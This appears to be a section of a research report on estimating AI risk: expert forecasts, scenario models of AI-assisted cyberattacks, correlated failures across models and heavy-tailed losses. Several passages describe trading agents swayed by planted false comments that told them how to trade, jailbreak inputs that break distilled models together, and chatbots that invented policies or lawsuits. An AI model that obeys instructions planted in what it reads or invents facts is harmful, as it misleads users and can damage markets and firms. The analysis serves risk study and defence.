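Most panellists expected "substantial" harm, the middle level on the scale, from most risks. They disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was, especially from risks without historical precedent, such as AI systems that pursue their own goals. One expert thought a catastrophe from such systems quite likely if nothing changes, because by 2030 models should be able to carry out software tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours. Others thought that today's kind of AI cannot have goals of its own. When all 272 panellists chose the three risks that worried them most, no risk was chosen by more than 27% of them.

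An average doesn't show how much the experts disagree. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities could come from a panel that agrees on 21.5%, or from one in which half say 1% and half say 42%. The published confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. It doesn't show how far apart their answers are, and all of those experts could be wrong in the same direction.

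The absence of a catastrophe in the past four years doesn't show that the panel is far too pessimistic. A 21.5% chance over five years is about 4.7% a year, and at that rate the chance of four years without a catastrophe is 82%.

### SaferAI's scenario models

It is easier to judge whether a clerk will notice a wrong invoice than whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2030. Scenario models are built on that difference, because they ask experts about one link at a time. The risk equation of Murray and colleagues belongs to a method for building such models, which SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk management, published in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to criminals and states that use AI to attack computer systems. The work has six steps:

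1. **Choose the scenarios.** The analysts combine types of attacker, target and method, then drop the combinations that are unrealistic, repetitive or unlikely to change much with AI. They kept nine, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.
2. **Build each chain.** Each chain runs from the number of attackers and their attempts to the damage per success. The analysts take the steps of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, and assume that the attacker must succeed at every step.
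3. **Set a baseline.** They estimate the damage that the same attackers would do without useful help from AI, using police and government data, security firms' reports and case studies.
4. **Choose indicators.** They select tests of AI systems whose results should be related to the risk. One was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and the other was BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities.
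5. **Estimate the effect of AI.** Experts judge how each number in the chain would change if the attackers had a model that could solve a given task in one of those tests.
6. **Combine the estimates.** The analysts run a Monte Carlo simulation in which each draw uses only one expert's estimates, so if that expert is pessimistic about several links at once, the result reflects it.

Linking the estimates to test scores lets analysts update the risk when a better model appears. They can look up the risk for its score without consulting the experts again. This works only until models solve the hardest tasks in the tests, after which scores can't rise.

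#### One chain: ransomware against a small firm

In one of the nine scenarios, a moderately skilled gang breaks into a small firm through a flaw in internet-facing software. The gang copies the firm's data, encrypts the originals, and demands money both to restore the files and to keep the copies private.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts about this chain, and nine took part. Each expert estimated the chain's ten uncertain numbers for five levels of AI ability, which made 50 estimates. For each, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated everything again.

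A simplified version with invented inputs shows how the chain works. Suppose 50 gangs each make 40 attempts a year. In each attempt, the gang has to get in (probability 0.25), run its program (0.8), spread through the network (0.5) and encrypt enough files to demand a ransom (0.5). The product of the four probabilities is 0.05, so 100 of the 2,000 attempts succeed. At $200,000 per successful attack, the damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of gangs, the attempts per gang, the probability of success and the damage per attack by 30% each, the total nearly triples to $57 million.

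In the real study, the nine experts expected AI to raise the damage substantially, but a few enormous simulated results pulled the average up so far that more than three-quarters of the results fell below it.

The experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers, perhaps because a probability can't exceed 1. Some of their estimates were also odd. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was only a third of the baseline without it, and another expert gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability.

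#### Human experts and AI estimators

Nine scenarios require thousands of estimates, more than a small group of busy experts can supply. The researchers therefore also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to make estimates in the roles of five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. They compared its estimates for the ransomware chain with those of the nine humans.

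The two groups' probability estimates were close, differing by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The AI estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If the AI estimates of the number of attackers and the damage are both 70% too low, the total is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of what it should be. In some cases, the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times higher than the AI's.

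The AI estimates also varied less, but five characters played by one model share that model's errors, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people. The model also sometimes predicted a smaller effect for an AI system that could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense because it was told that such a system could solve all the easier ones too.

Only the ransomware chain had a panel of human estimators. The results for the other eight scenarios come from the AI estimator, whose output one human expert checked for implausible values. In the models, the AI systems of October 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues attribute the reductions partly to the AI estimator. It predicted that unreliable tools would hinder attackers, and it gave narrower ranges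 than the baseline, which excluded the largest losses.

They describe all the results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that experts can see where they disagree with one another. Someone who thinks the total is ten times too high can check each estimate in the chain to find the one responsible, which they couldn't do with only a final figure such as "21.5% by 2030".

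### What must change to model an accident

A faulty update has no attacker behind it, so several parts of SaferAI's chain need a replacement:

| Part of the chain | Cyberattack | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Attackers × attempts per attacker | Updates, outages or unusual requests per year |
| Links | The attacker succeeds at each step | Each safeguard fails to stop the fault |
| Harm | Damage to one victim | Damage to everyone who relies on the faulty version |
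| Baseline | The same attackers without AI | The same people with a model that works |
| Indicator | Tests of hacking ability | Error rates, and the time it takes to notice a fault |

The trigger is easier to estimate for a faulty update than for ransomware, since a developer knows how many updates it releases, while gangs don't publish how often they fail. The harm is harder to estimate because the estimator has to count a faulty update that harms thousands of firms as one event with a very large loss, whereas ransomware attempts are largely separate events.

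The indicator causes the most trouble. In the cyber models, a better test score generally means more danger, because a more capable AI system is more helpful to an attacker. For accidents, a better score could mean more danger or less, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes but people check it less and give it wider permissions. Suppose a new version makes half as many errors per payment, and firms respond by letting it send three times as many payments without approval. The number of wrong payments that nobody stops rises by half, even though a test of the model alone would show only the improvement.

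Murray and colleagues do not claim to cover diffuse harms that cascade over time, and their method can't estimate such harms from accidents either. A chain can include 3,000 cases of kidney damage from a dosing error, but not everything that follows if patients lose trust in their doctors, because that harm has no final link at which to stop counting.

### Estimates in bands

*Probabilistic risk assessment* is the general name for calculating the risk of a complex system from the possible sequences of events within it, and the nuclear industry has long relied on it. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) have adapted it for AI. As Murray and colleagues describe their approach, the analyst starts from what a model can do, what it knows and what it has access to, works out the hazards, and then traces how each one could lead to harm. The probability of a harmful scenario is the product of three terms:

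*P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)*

For an accident, the terms would be the probability that a flaw exists, that ordinary use triggers it and that harm follows.

The analyst assigns each scenario a probability band that spans whole orders of magnitude, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100", instead of an exact probability. Experts who would never agree on 0.4% or 0.7% may readily agree on that band. The analyst then combines the band with a level of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, in a table with ten levels of risk.

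Bands also have drawbacks. They separate probabilities of 0.9% and 1.1%, although the difference is meaningless, but group 1.1% with 9.9%. Multiplying the terms also compounds their uncertainty. This happens in SaferAI's method too, but its simulations at least show which results within the range are likely.

The two approaches also differ in how they choose scenarios. Murray and colleagues find the search for hazards in probabilistic risk assessment systematic, but say it can produce an overwhelming number of them. Their own short list is manageable but may omit an important scenario. Analysts can choose nine typical attacks with some confidence because police and security firms have recorded how hackers behave. For accidents, the risk of omission is a serious weakness because nobody has a comparable record of how widely used models fail.

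### Testing a scenario model against the record

An estimator can use all three sources for the same failure. Suppose the estimator wants to know how often a faulty update to a popular chatbot will cause mass casualties. The record of GPT-4o suggests about one seriously faulty release a year, from a sample of one. For the rest of the chain, suppose a panel of experts gives these probabilities, which are invented for illustration: 0.2 that the fault concerns something dangerous, 0.3 that nobody notices it for weeks, and 0.5 that enough people act on the bad answers to cause mass casualties. Multiplying the rate by these probabilities gives 0.03 a year, or one such disaster in about 33 years.

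If each of those three judgements is three times too high, the true figure is one in about 900 years. The estimator can't use the record to choose between the two figures, because the chance of four years without a disaster would be 89% under the original estimate and 99.6% under the lower one.

The record can reveal a much larger error. If the experts had given each link a probability of 0.9, the model would have predicted 0.73 disasters a year, and the chance of four years without one would have been only about 5%. The estimator should then ask the experts which link they had overrated. Murray and colleagues see this as a reason to put numbers on a risk. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage doesn't appear, it is clear that something in the model was wrong, but a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to disprove.

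## Estimating whether many systems fail together

Two estimators can agree on how likely a failure is at each firm and still disagree by a factor of nearly fifty about the cost of a bad year. In the earlier example, a thousand firms each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. If each failure costs the firm $10 million, the average loss is $100 million a year whether or not the firms fail together, but a bad year costs far more if they do.

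If the faults are independent, about 21 firms fail in the worst year in a thousand, and the total loss is $210 million. If all the risk comes from one fault that every firm shares, there is a 1% chance each year that the firms together lose $10 billion. The real risk probably lies between these two cases. If a tenth of each firm's risk comes from a shared fault and the rest from its own faults, the shared fault has a 0.1% chance of occurring each year, so the $10 billion loss comes once in a thousand years on average.

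| Share of each firm's risk that comes from a shared fault | Average yearly loss | One-in-a-thousand-years loss | How often all 1,000 firms fail at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $210 million | Practically never |
| 1% | $100 million | $210 million | Once in 10,000 years |
| 10% | $100 million | $10 billion | Once in 1,000 years |
| 100% | $100 million | $10 billion | Once in 100 years |

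Engineers who assess nuclear power plants also divide risk this way, and call the shared part the beta factor. If an estimator can't tell whether it is 1% or 10%, the one-in-a-thousand-years loss could be as low as $210 million or as high as $10 billion.

A small shared part matters so much because adding more firms doesn't dilute it. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give the general formula. Variance measures how widely results scatter around their average, and correlation measures how closely two firms' results move together, from 0 for no link to 1 for a perfect match. If N firms each have variance σ² and the average correlation between pairs is ρ, then

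*variance of the firms' average loss = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²*

The part divided by N shrinks as firms join, but ρσ² stays the same. When a tenth of the risk is shared, the correlation is about 0.1, and the thousand firms spread their risk only about as well as ten independent firms would. Nagaraj proves a similar result for the average loss in the worst years, which adding firms cannot reduce below a certain level.

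Firms can also fail together because one failure causes the next. In one of Nagaraj's models, AI agents take cues from each other, so one agent's harmful action makes others more likely to act harmfully. If the agents defer to each other more under stress, their failures become correlated even without a common fault.

### Why one firm's records are not enough

In every row of the table, each firm has a 1% chance of a loss each year and an 82% chance of no loss over twenty years. An analyst who recorded only how often each of the thousand firms had failed would therefore arrive at the same 1% for every row.

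Pooling the firms' records helps if they include dates. If faults were independent, twenty years of records would show about 200 losses scattered over the period. If the firms shared all their risk, the records would most likely show no losses, or else a thousand on the same day.

But even pooled records won't reveal a shared part of 10%. The firms' own faults would produce about 180 losses in twenty years, and there is a 98% chance the shared fault would not have occurred by then. Nobody knows the true failure rate in advance, so 180 scattered losses would look like independent faults at a slightly lower rate. Before any joint failure occurs, the estimator therefore has to look for reasons why systems might fail together.

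### The idea of algorithmic monoculture

A monoculture is a field planted with a single variety of crop, which one disease can destroy. In 2003, Daniel Geer and colleagues applied the idea to computer security, warning that the dominance of Microsoft's products left many machines open to the same attack. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) extended it to algorithms that make decisions about people. They proved that when firms all adopt the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces and nothing goes wrong with it.

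Suppose two employers each mistakenly reject 15% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent. About 2% of good applicants are rejected by both. Then both employers start using the same screening program, which mistakenly rejects only 10% of good applicants. Each employer now makes fewer mistakes, but the share of good applicants rejected by both rises to 10%.

In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues introduced a way to measure outcome homogenization, their term for different systems failing the same people. The analyst counts how often every system fails the same person and compares that with the rate expected if the systems failed independently. Bommasani and colleagues suspected that systems built from the same data or the same foundation model would show more homogenization.

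Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study of nine commercial systems from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, using data from 2020 to 2022. Three systems handled text, three handled images and three handled speech. Within each group, the systems all failed or all succeeded on the same case more often than they would have if their errors were independent. When one system became more accurate, the improvement mostly helped people whom the other systems already handled correctly, and did little for those whom every system failed.

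Shared failures may also affect one group more than another. The same researchers compared three AI models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin conditions. The models succeeded or failed together more often than expected on darker skin, and slightly less often than expected on light skin. The dermatologists showed no such difference between skin tones.

### How often language models give the same wrong answer

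The simplest way to compare language models is to give them the same exam. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If the models had picked at random among the wrong answers, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100% across these questions. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, which make models that all know the right answer appear to fail together.

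*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared many more models, using two public leaderboards that rank models by their exam results. Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 60% of the time on Helm. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

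In one unusual case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them. Someone estimating harm from a list of suppliers would have counted them as two separate systems.

Using the 60% as the correlation in the thousand-firm example would be a mistake, because it covers only questions that both models get wrong and doesn't measure how often they fail together. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong and, when both are wrong, give the same answer 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 2.4%. If they always get the same questions wrong, those figures rise to 20% and 12%.

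Whether the wrong answers have to match also depends on the kind of harm. If one model suggests too high a dose and another too low a dose, both patients suffer. But if one trading agent buys too much and another sells too much, their errors partly cancel and the market price barely moves.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which language models scored real résumés and each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had chosen at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. If all 20 had relied on one model's ranking for the same job, every employer would have interviewed the same people, and the other 75% of applicants would have received no interviews. Some of these rejections were correct, since some applicants were unsuited to the job.

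In a more realistic version, each employer could hire only one person and each applicant could take only one job. Applicants who found work then got jobs they liked better when all employers used the same model, because anyone one employer wanted also had offers from the others. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a mathematical limit on how much welfare a hiring market can lose when employers share an algorithm, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it models. This is a fair objection to treating every shared algorithm as a disaster. But it relies on the fact that when one applicant loses a job, another usually gets it, and there is no such offsetting benefit when a patient receives the wrong dose.

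### What makes models fail together

Two AI models can fail together even if they have nothing in common, because some cases are hard for all models. Ghanem (2026) explains this in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* with a probability model that Eckhardt and Lee devised for ordinary software. Suppose 10% of cases are hard, and each of two AI models fails on half of the hard cases but only 1% of the easy ones. Each fails on 5.9% of cases overall, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on about 0.35%. Both actually fail on about 2.5%, about seven times as many, because their failures are concentrated in the same hard cases.

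Shared training data also makes it more likely that many systems fail together. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) consider a rare group of people who may be missing from the data. Suppose the group makes up one person in 10,000 and developers train five models on one sample of 10,000 people. The sample has a 37% chance of containing nobody from the group, in which case all five models may misjudge its members. If each developer had drawn its own sample, the chance that all five samples missed the group would be under 1%.

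Retraining a model on the same data doesn't fix this kind of gap. Cohen and colleagues distinguish it from errors caused by chance during training, such as those from the random numbers a model starts with. Training several models with different random numbers can reduce those errors, but fixing a gap in the data requires new, independent data. Models that different developers train on the same public web pages may have the same gaps, even if the developers share no code.

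Kim and colleagues found that models gave the same wrong answer more often when they came from the same company, shared an underlying architecture, or were more accurate. On Helm, two models that were both one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed on about 13 percentage points more of their errors than an average pair, while coming from the same company added only about 2 points. But on the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added about 5 points and a shared company added nearly 7.

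The link with accuracy may partly reflect the questions, because an accurate model gets only the hardest ones wrong, and those may be the ones with a single tempting wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth and better models may be more likely to choose them.

A buyer who knows nothing about how models were made could compare what they write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, did this with a file-compression program, which makes a text smaller by finding repeated patterns. If C is the size of a text after compression, the distance between texts A and B is

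*distance = (C(A and B together) − smaller of C(A) and C(B)) ÷ larger of C(A) and C(B)*

If texts A and B each compress to 1,000 bytes and together compress to 1,600, the distance is 0.6. If B mostly repeats patterns in A, the pair might compress to 1,050 bytes, giving a distance of 0.05.

The researchers collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how differently each pair of models wrote. They scrambled the texts to find how much of each difference came from the mix of characters, and removed that part. Then they checked how often each of the 703 pairs gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The correlation was −0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to −0.12, and it was negative on all ten tests.

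Similarity in writing is modestly linked to shared errors, but it is a more useful guide than similarity in the meaning of answers. When Tieman and Markou sorted pairs of systems by how similarly they wrote, agreement on wrong answers beyond chance fell by about half from the most similar pairs to the most different. It hardly changed when they sorted the pairs by the meaning of their answers. Even the pairs that wrote most differently shared more errors than chance would produce, and the study did not test whether choosing such a pair would give a buyer a more reliable system.

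### Trading agents in a simulated market

Exams can't show what happens when models act on each other's results, so Ross and colleagues studied language models as traders. They first gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and set aside the part of each trade that responded to a gap between the price and the asset's true value, which left each model's own habits. Pairs of more capable models had more similar habits, and coming from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that two capable models from different companies are more alike than two weak models from one company.

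The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The seven models came from four companies, with at most two from each, so only three of the 21 pairs share a company. A test with so few such pairs could easily miss a real effect, and Kim and colleagues, who studied hundreds of models, did find one. The result for capability is better supported because it agrees with what Kim and colleagues found on both leaderboards.

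Ross and colleagues then built a market with one asset, whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the researchers gradually replaced them with copies of one language model. When the copies had accurate information, their similarity did no damage, and the price stayed closer to the true value as more of them traded.

The result reversed when every agent read eight false comments in each round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AI agents, the average price error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but with the false comments only 68% of orders from Google's Gemini model did, 54% from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the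 three.

The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured how readily the models follow instructions in what they read. Each simulated market contained only one kind of model. The experiment shows that a shared source of false information can make identical agents fail together, but not whether a mixture of models would have resisted it.

### Weaknesses passed on by a common teacher

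Developers often train a new model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. This is cheaper than training from scratch, but the new model may inherit the stronger one's weaknesses. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured this by counting how many malicious inputs an attacker would need to make every model in a group comply with a harmful request. The attacker needs about one input per model if each model has its own weaknesses, but only one in total if they all have the same weakness.

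The researchers began with a group of eight models from five developers and a group of six less varied models. They trained every model on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and then on answers from Claude Opus 4.6. The average number of inputs needed fell each time:

| | Before distillation | After training on DeepSeek-R1's answers | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
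| Eight models | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |

After both rounds of training, each input broke an average of three or four models in the less varied group. Even fewer inputs may be enough to break the same models, because the search could have missed more efficient combinations.

Testing each model separately would have revealed less of the change. In another group of ten small models, the number of inputs needed to break 85% of the group fell by 15%, while the models' individual resistance to attack fell by about 5%. Some of the increase in shared risk therefore came from individual models becoming weaker, but most of it probably came from weaknesses the models now had in common.

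Sharing a system affects the probability of a failure as well as its size. In the thousand-firm example, each firm's risk stayed at 1% however much the firms shared. But an attacker who can reach a thousand firms with the effort of reaching one has more reason to try, and Nagaraj finds that in that case a monoculture becomes a more attractive target as it grows. An estimate of attack frequency based on a time when firms used many different systems may therefore be too low.

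### Whether several suppliers help

Buying AI systems from more than one supplier only partly protects against shared faults. Ghanem lists what two systems can have in common: their training data, the model or teacher they descend from, the training procedure, the surrounding tools and instructions, the method they use to check work, and the standard they check it against. A second supplier mainly brings a different training procedure and sometimes a different parent model or teacher. The training data may still overlap heavily, and a firm that gives both systems the same faulty instructions will get the same faulty results.

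Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, tested supplier diversity directly by repeating a 1986 experiment with AI coding agents instead of human programmers. In the original experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program, and found that the programs failed together far more often than chance would explain. The agents used 23 models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages. Of their 69 programs, 48 passed a first check, and the researchers ran those on a million random inputs.

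At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of these shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The task required the smallest circle that contains three points, but agents from different companies calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Using a different company's agent or a different programming language did not reliably prevent the error.

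Still, when Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. That overstates the benefit for a typical program, because one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting protects well against one bad program, but it fails when two of the three make the same mistake. About a third of the trios failed at least once, and the worst failed on 419 inputs.

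A single firm can use several models to check each other in this way. Diversity across a market reduces the number of firms that a fault in one model reaches, even if each firm relies on only one model. Suppose four suppliers each serve 250 of the thousand firms, and each supplier has a 1% chance per year of a fault that hits all its customers. If the faults are independent, some supplier fails in about 4% of years, at a cost of $2.5 billion. A $10 billion loss would require all four to fail in the same year, a one in 100 million chance.

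Suppose that a tenth of each supplier's risk comes from something all four share, such as their training data. The $10 billion loss then happens about once in a thousand years. That is still ten times rarer than with a single supplier, so diversity is worth having, but adding more suppliers with the same training data would not make the loss any rarer. Real markets are also less evenly divided than this example, since three providers account for most deployments.

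Buying from two suppliers can increase a firm's risk. If a payroll system needs one model to read timesheets and another to issue payments, it stops when either fails. If each model has a 1% chance of failing, the system has about a 2% chance of stopping. A second supplier reduces the risk only if it can do the same work as the first.

Using a range of models can also reduce accuracy. In the job-market simulation by Kim and colleagues, employers did best when they all used the latest models, even though those models made more similar errors than randomly chosen models did. Suppose the best model causes a failure at all thousand firms in 1% of years, while a range of weaker models would cause independent failures at 3% of the firms each year. Switching to the weaker models would remove the $10 billion loss but raise the average annual loss from $100 million to $300 million. Each firm would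 triple its own risk to protect the others, so few would switch voluntarily. A government worried about a thousand simultaneous failures might still prefer the weaker models.

### From test results to real losses

None of these studies measures how often firms lose money or patients suffer harm together. The exams show that models make similar mistakes on difficult questions, but a firm may ask mostly easy ones, or its staff may catch the errors. Real products also add tools, memory and instructions to a model, which Tieman and Markou say could make failures either more or less alike. Ron and colleagues used a single programming task and did not test network outages or crashes. Ross and colleagues used a market with one asset and a simplified form of trading. A real exchange might halt trading before the error grew, or losses might spread to other assets.

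Connor Toups, the lead author of the paper on nine commercial systems, told Stanford HAI that his team didn't know where the systems were in use or whom they affected. The team could show that some people were failed by every system, but not how much harm this caused them.

Better estimates would need three kinds of data. The first is a dated record of failures from many firms, including the model and version each firm was using. If forty firms report wrong invoices in the same week and all use the same version of the same model, the cause is probably shared, even if each firm thought the problem was its own.

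Another method is to test whole systems in use, with their human checks in place. A regulator could send the same difficult cases to a hundred hospitals and count how often several get the same case wrong. Ghanem proposes a similar test for a system that checks another's work. The test divides the share of the first system's own errors that the checker misses by the share of independently planted errors that it misses. If the checker misses 40% of the system's own errors but only 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 4, and the two systems share blind spots. A ratio of 1 would mean that their failures are independent.

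Estimators also need to know each model's origins, including its training data and any teacher model. Suppliers often keep this secret, and a company's name is a poor guide to it, since the Google and Writer models made matching errors despite coming from different companies.

Serious shared failures are too rare to count, but minor ones can provide a first estimate. Suppose each of the thousand firms has 20 minor AI failures in a year, and one of the 20 (5%) comes from a fault that hit every firm. If the same share applies to serious failures, the $10 billion loss comes about once in 2,000 years. The share may differ for serious failures, because firms may check each other's warnings more carefully when a lot is at stake, or an attacker may look for a weakness they all share. If it is 10%, the loss comes about once in 1,000 years. Nagaraj's figures are only illustrative, and he says the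 main unsolved problem is fitting such models to data from real deployments.

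## Estimating the largest losses

In the example of a thousand firms that share one model, every failure cost a firm $10 million, so the worst possible year cost $10 billion. Most real failures cost little, a few cost a great deal, and the largest may cost more than all the others combined. Such losses have a *heavy tail*, and an estimate based on the typical failure will miss much of the expected loss.

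Human height has a light tail, so adding the tallest person alive to a sample of a thousand people hardly changes the average. Wealth has a heavy tail. If a billionaire joins a thousand households that own $200,000 each, the average rises to about $1.2 million.

### The Pareto distribution

The simplest model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who found the pattern in records of income:

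*probability that a loss exceeds x = (smallest loss ÷ x)^α*

The exponent α sets how quickly large losses become rare, and a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. If the smallest loss is $1 million and the exponent is 2, one failure in 100 costs more than $10 million. If the exponent is 1.1, about one in 13 does. A second formula gives the share of the total that comes from the largest events:

*share of all losses caused by the largest fraction p of events = p^(1 − 1/α)*

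| Exponent | Average loss | Share of losses from the largest 1% of events | Chance that a failure costs over $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.5 million | 5% | 1 in 1 billion |
| 2 | $2 million | 10% | 1 in 1 million |
| 1.5 | $3 million | 22% | 1 in 32,000 |
| 1.1 | $11 million | 66% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 | Infinite | Not defined | 1 in 1,000 |

At an exponent of 1 or below, the average is infinite, so the average of the recorded losses never settles, because eventually a new loss is large enough to raise it again. Real losses can't exceed the total value of what could be lost, so the true average must be finite, but any estimate of it depends on the assumed maximum. With an exponent of 0.8, the average loss is $36 million if no failure can cost more than $100 billion, and $155 million if the maximum is $100 trillion.

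Insurers normally reduce risk by selling many policies. With an exponent below 1, selling more policies increases the risk, even if the policies are unrelated. At 0.8, an insurer with 100 policies needs about 316 times the reserve it needs for one policy to keep the same small chance of running out of money. Trout and colleagues warn that AI insurance could reach this position, where each new policy adds more catastrophic risk than its premium covers.

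### What a short record leaves out

With an exponent of 1.1, the largest 0.1% of failures cause 53% of all losses. A database of 100 failures has a 90% chance of containing none of these. The average loss in such a database will usually be far below the true average, and the error can't be detected from the data alone.

The exponent is also hard to estimate. Its standard error is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of failures. If 30 recorded failures give an estimate of 1.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.96 to 2.04, so the average loss could be anywhere from $2 million to infinite. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 on either side would take about 860 failures, each with a reliable dollar figure. Incident databases gain hundreds of entries a year, but according to Trout and colleagues they lack the detail insurers need to set prices. Many lawsuits also end in private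 settlements that keep the final cost from becoming public.

Recorded failures may also be the wrong kind for estimating the largest losses. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings. Most incidents involved misinformation, and the lawsuits were concentrated on intellectual property. Neither is a good guide to what would happen if a fault in one model stopped payments at thousands of firms.

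Frequency and size can also move in opposite directions. Trout and colleagues compared an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use and found that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, though they consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. Over roughly the same period, the largest claims grew. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot described a refund policy that did not exist, and a tribunal made the airline honour it. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is now seeking more than $110 million from Google. According to its complaint, as described in *The coverage gap*, Google's AI search summaries described a nonexistent lawsuit by the state's attorney general against the company, and customers cancelled their contracts.

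Making failures less frequent doesn't help much if the tail of the loss distribution becomes heavier at the same time. If failures become 80% rarer but the tail exponent drops from 2 to 1.1, the average failure costs $11 million instead of $2 million, and the expected loss rises by 10%.

### CrowdStrike and NotPetya

Since AI has not yet caused a loss of tens of billions of dollars, estimators can look at other software that has.

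On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines needed repair by hand, and airlines, hospitals and banks lost days of work. Within days Patrick Anderson, whose firm specialises in the cost of strikes and other disruptions, said the cost could easily exceed $1 billion. Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud outages, then estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion and expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of them. Trout and colleagues cite estimates of tens of billions of dollars in losses for the United States.

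The NotPetya attack began in June 2017, when hackers whom the American and British governments identified as Russian military put malicious code into an update of a Ukrainian accounting program. The code spread through the networks of multinational companies that used the program in their Ukrainian offices, and made their data unreadable. In July the risk-modelling firm Cyence estimated the worldwide cost at $850 million. A White House assessment later put it above $10 billion. The drug company Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers.

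| | First estimate | Later estimate | Largely left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Over $1 billion (Anderson) | $5.4 billion (Parametrix); tens of billions in the US (cited by Trout and colleagues) | Parametrix counted only the Fortune 500, without Microsoft, so it omitted smaller firms, foreign firms, and the time of passengers and patients |
| NotPetya | $850 million (Cyence) | Over $10 billion (White House) | The first figure came before most companies had reported their losses; neither figure measures harm to health or well-being |

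In both cases the first figure was too low by a factor of ten or more. Early estimates cover only the losses people can already count, and a company still rebuilding its network doesn't yet know what it has lost. Two cases are too few to establish a general correction factor, but they are a good reason to distrust any total published in the first week of an AI failure.

Luck also affected the size of these losses. The shipping company Maersk recovered its network partly because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one server before NotPetya could reach it. Without that server, recovery would probably have taken longer and cost more.

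These two events allow a rough extrapolation. If they are the only software failures above $10 billion in ten years, the rate is 0.2 a year. With an exponent of 1.1, failures above $100 billion would then happen about once in 63 years, and with an exponent of 2, about once in 500 years. The rate is uncertain too, because two events in ten years are compatible with 0.024 to 0.72 a year, which widens the range to between once in 17 years and once in 4,000 years.

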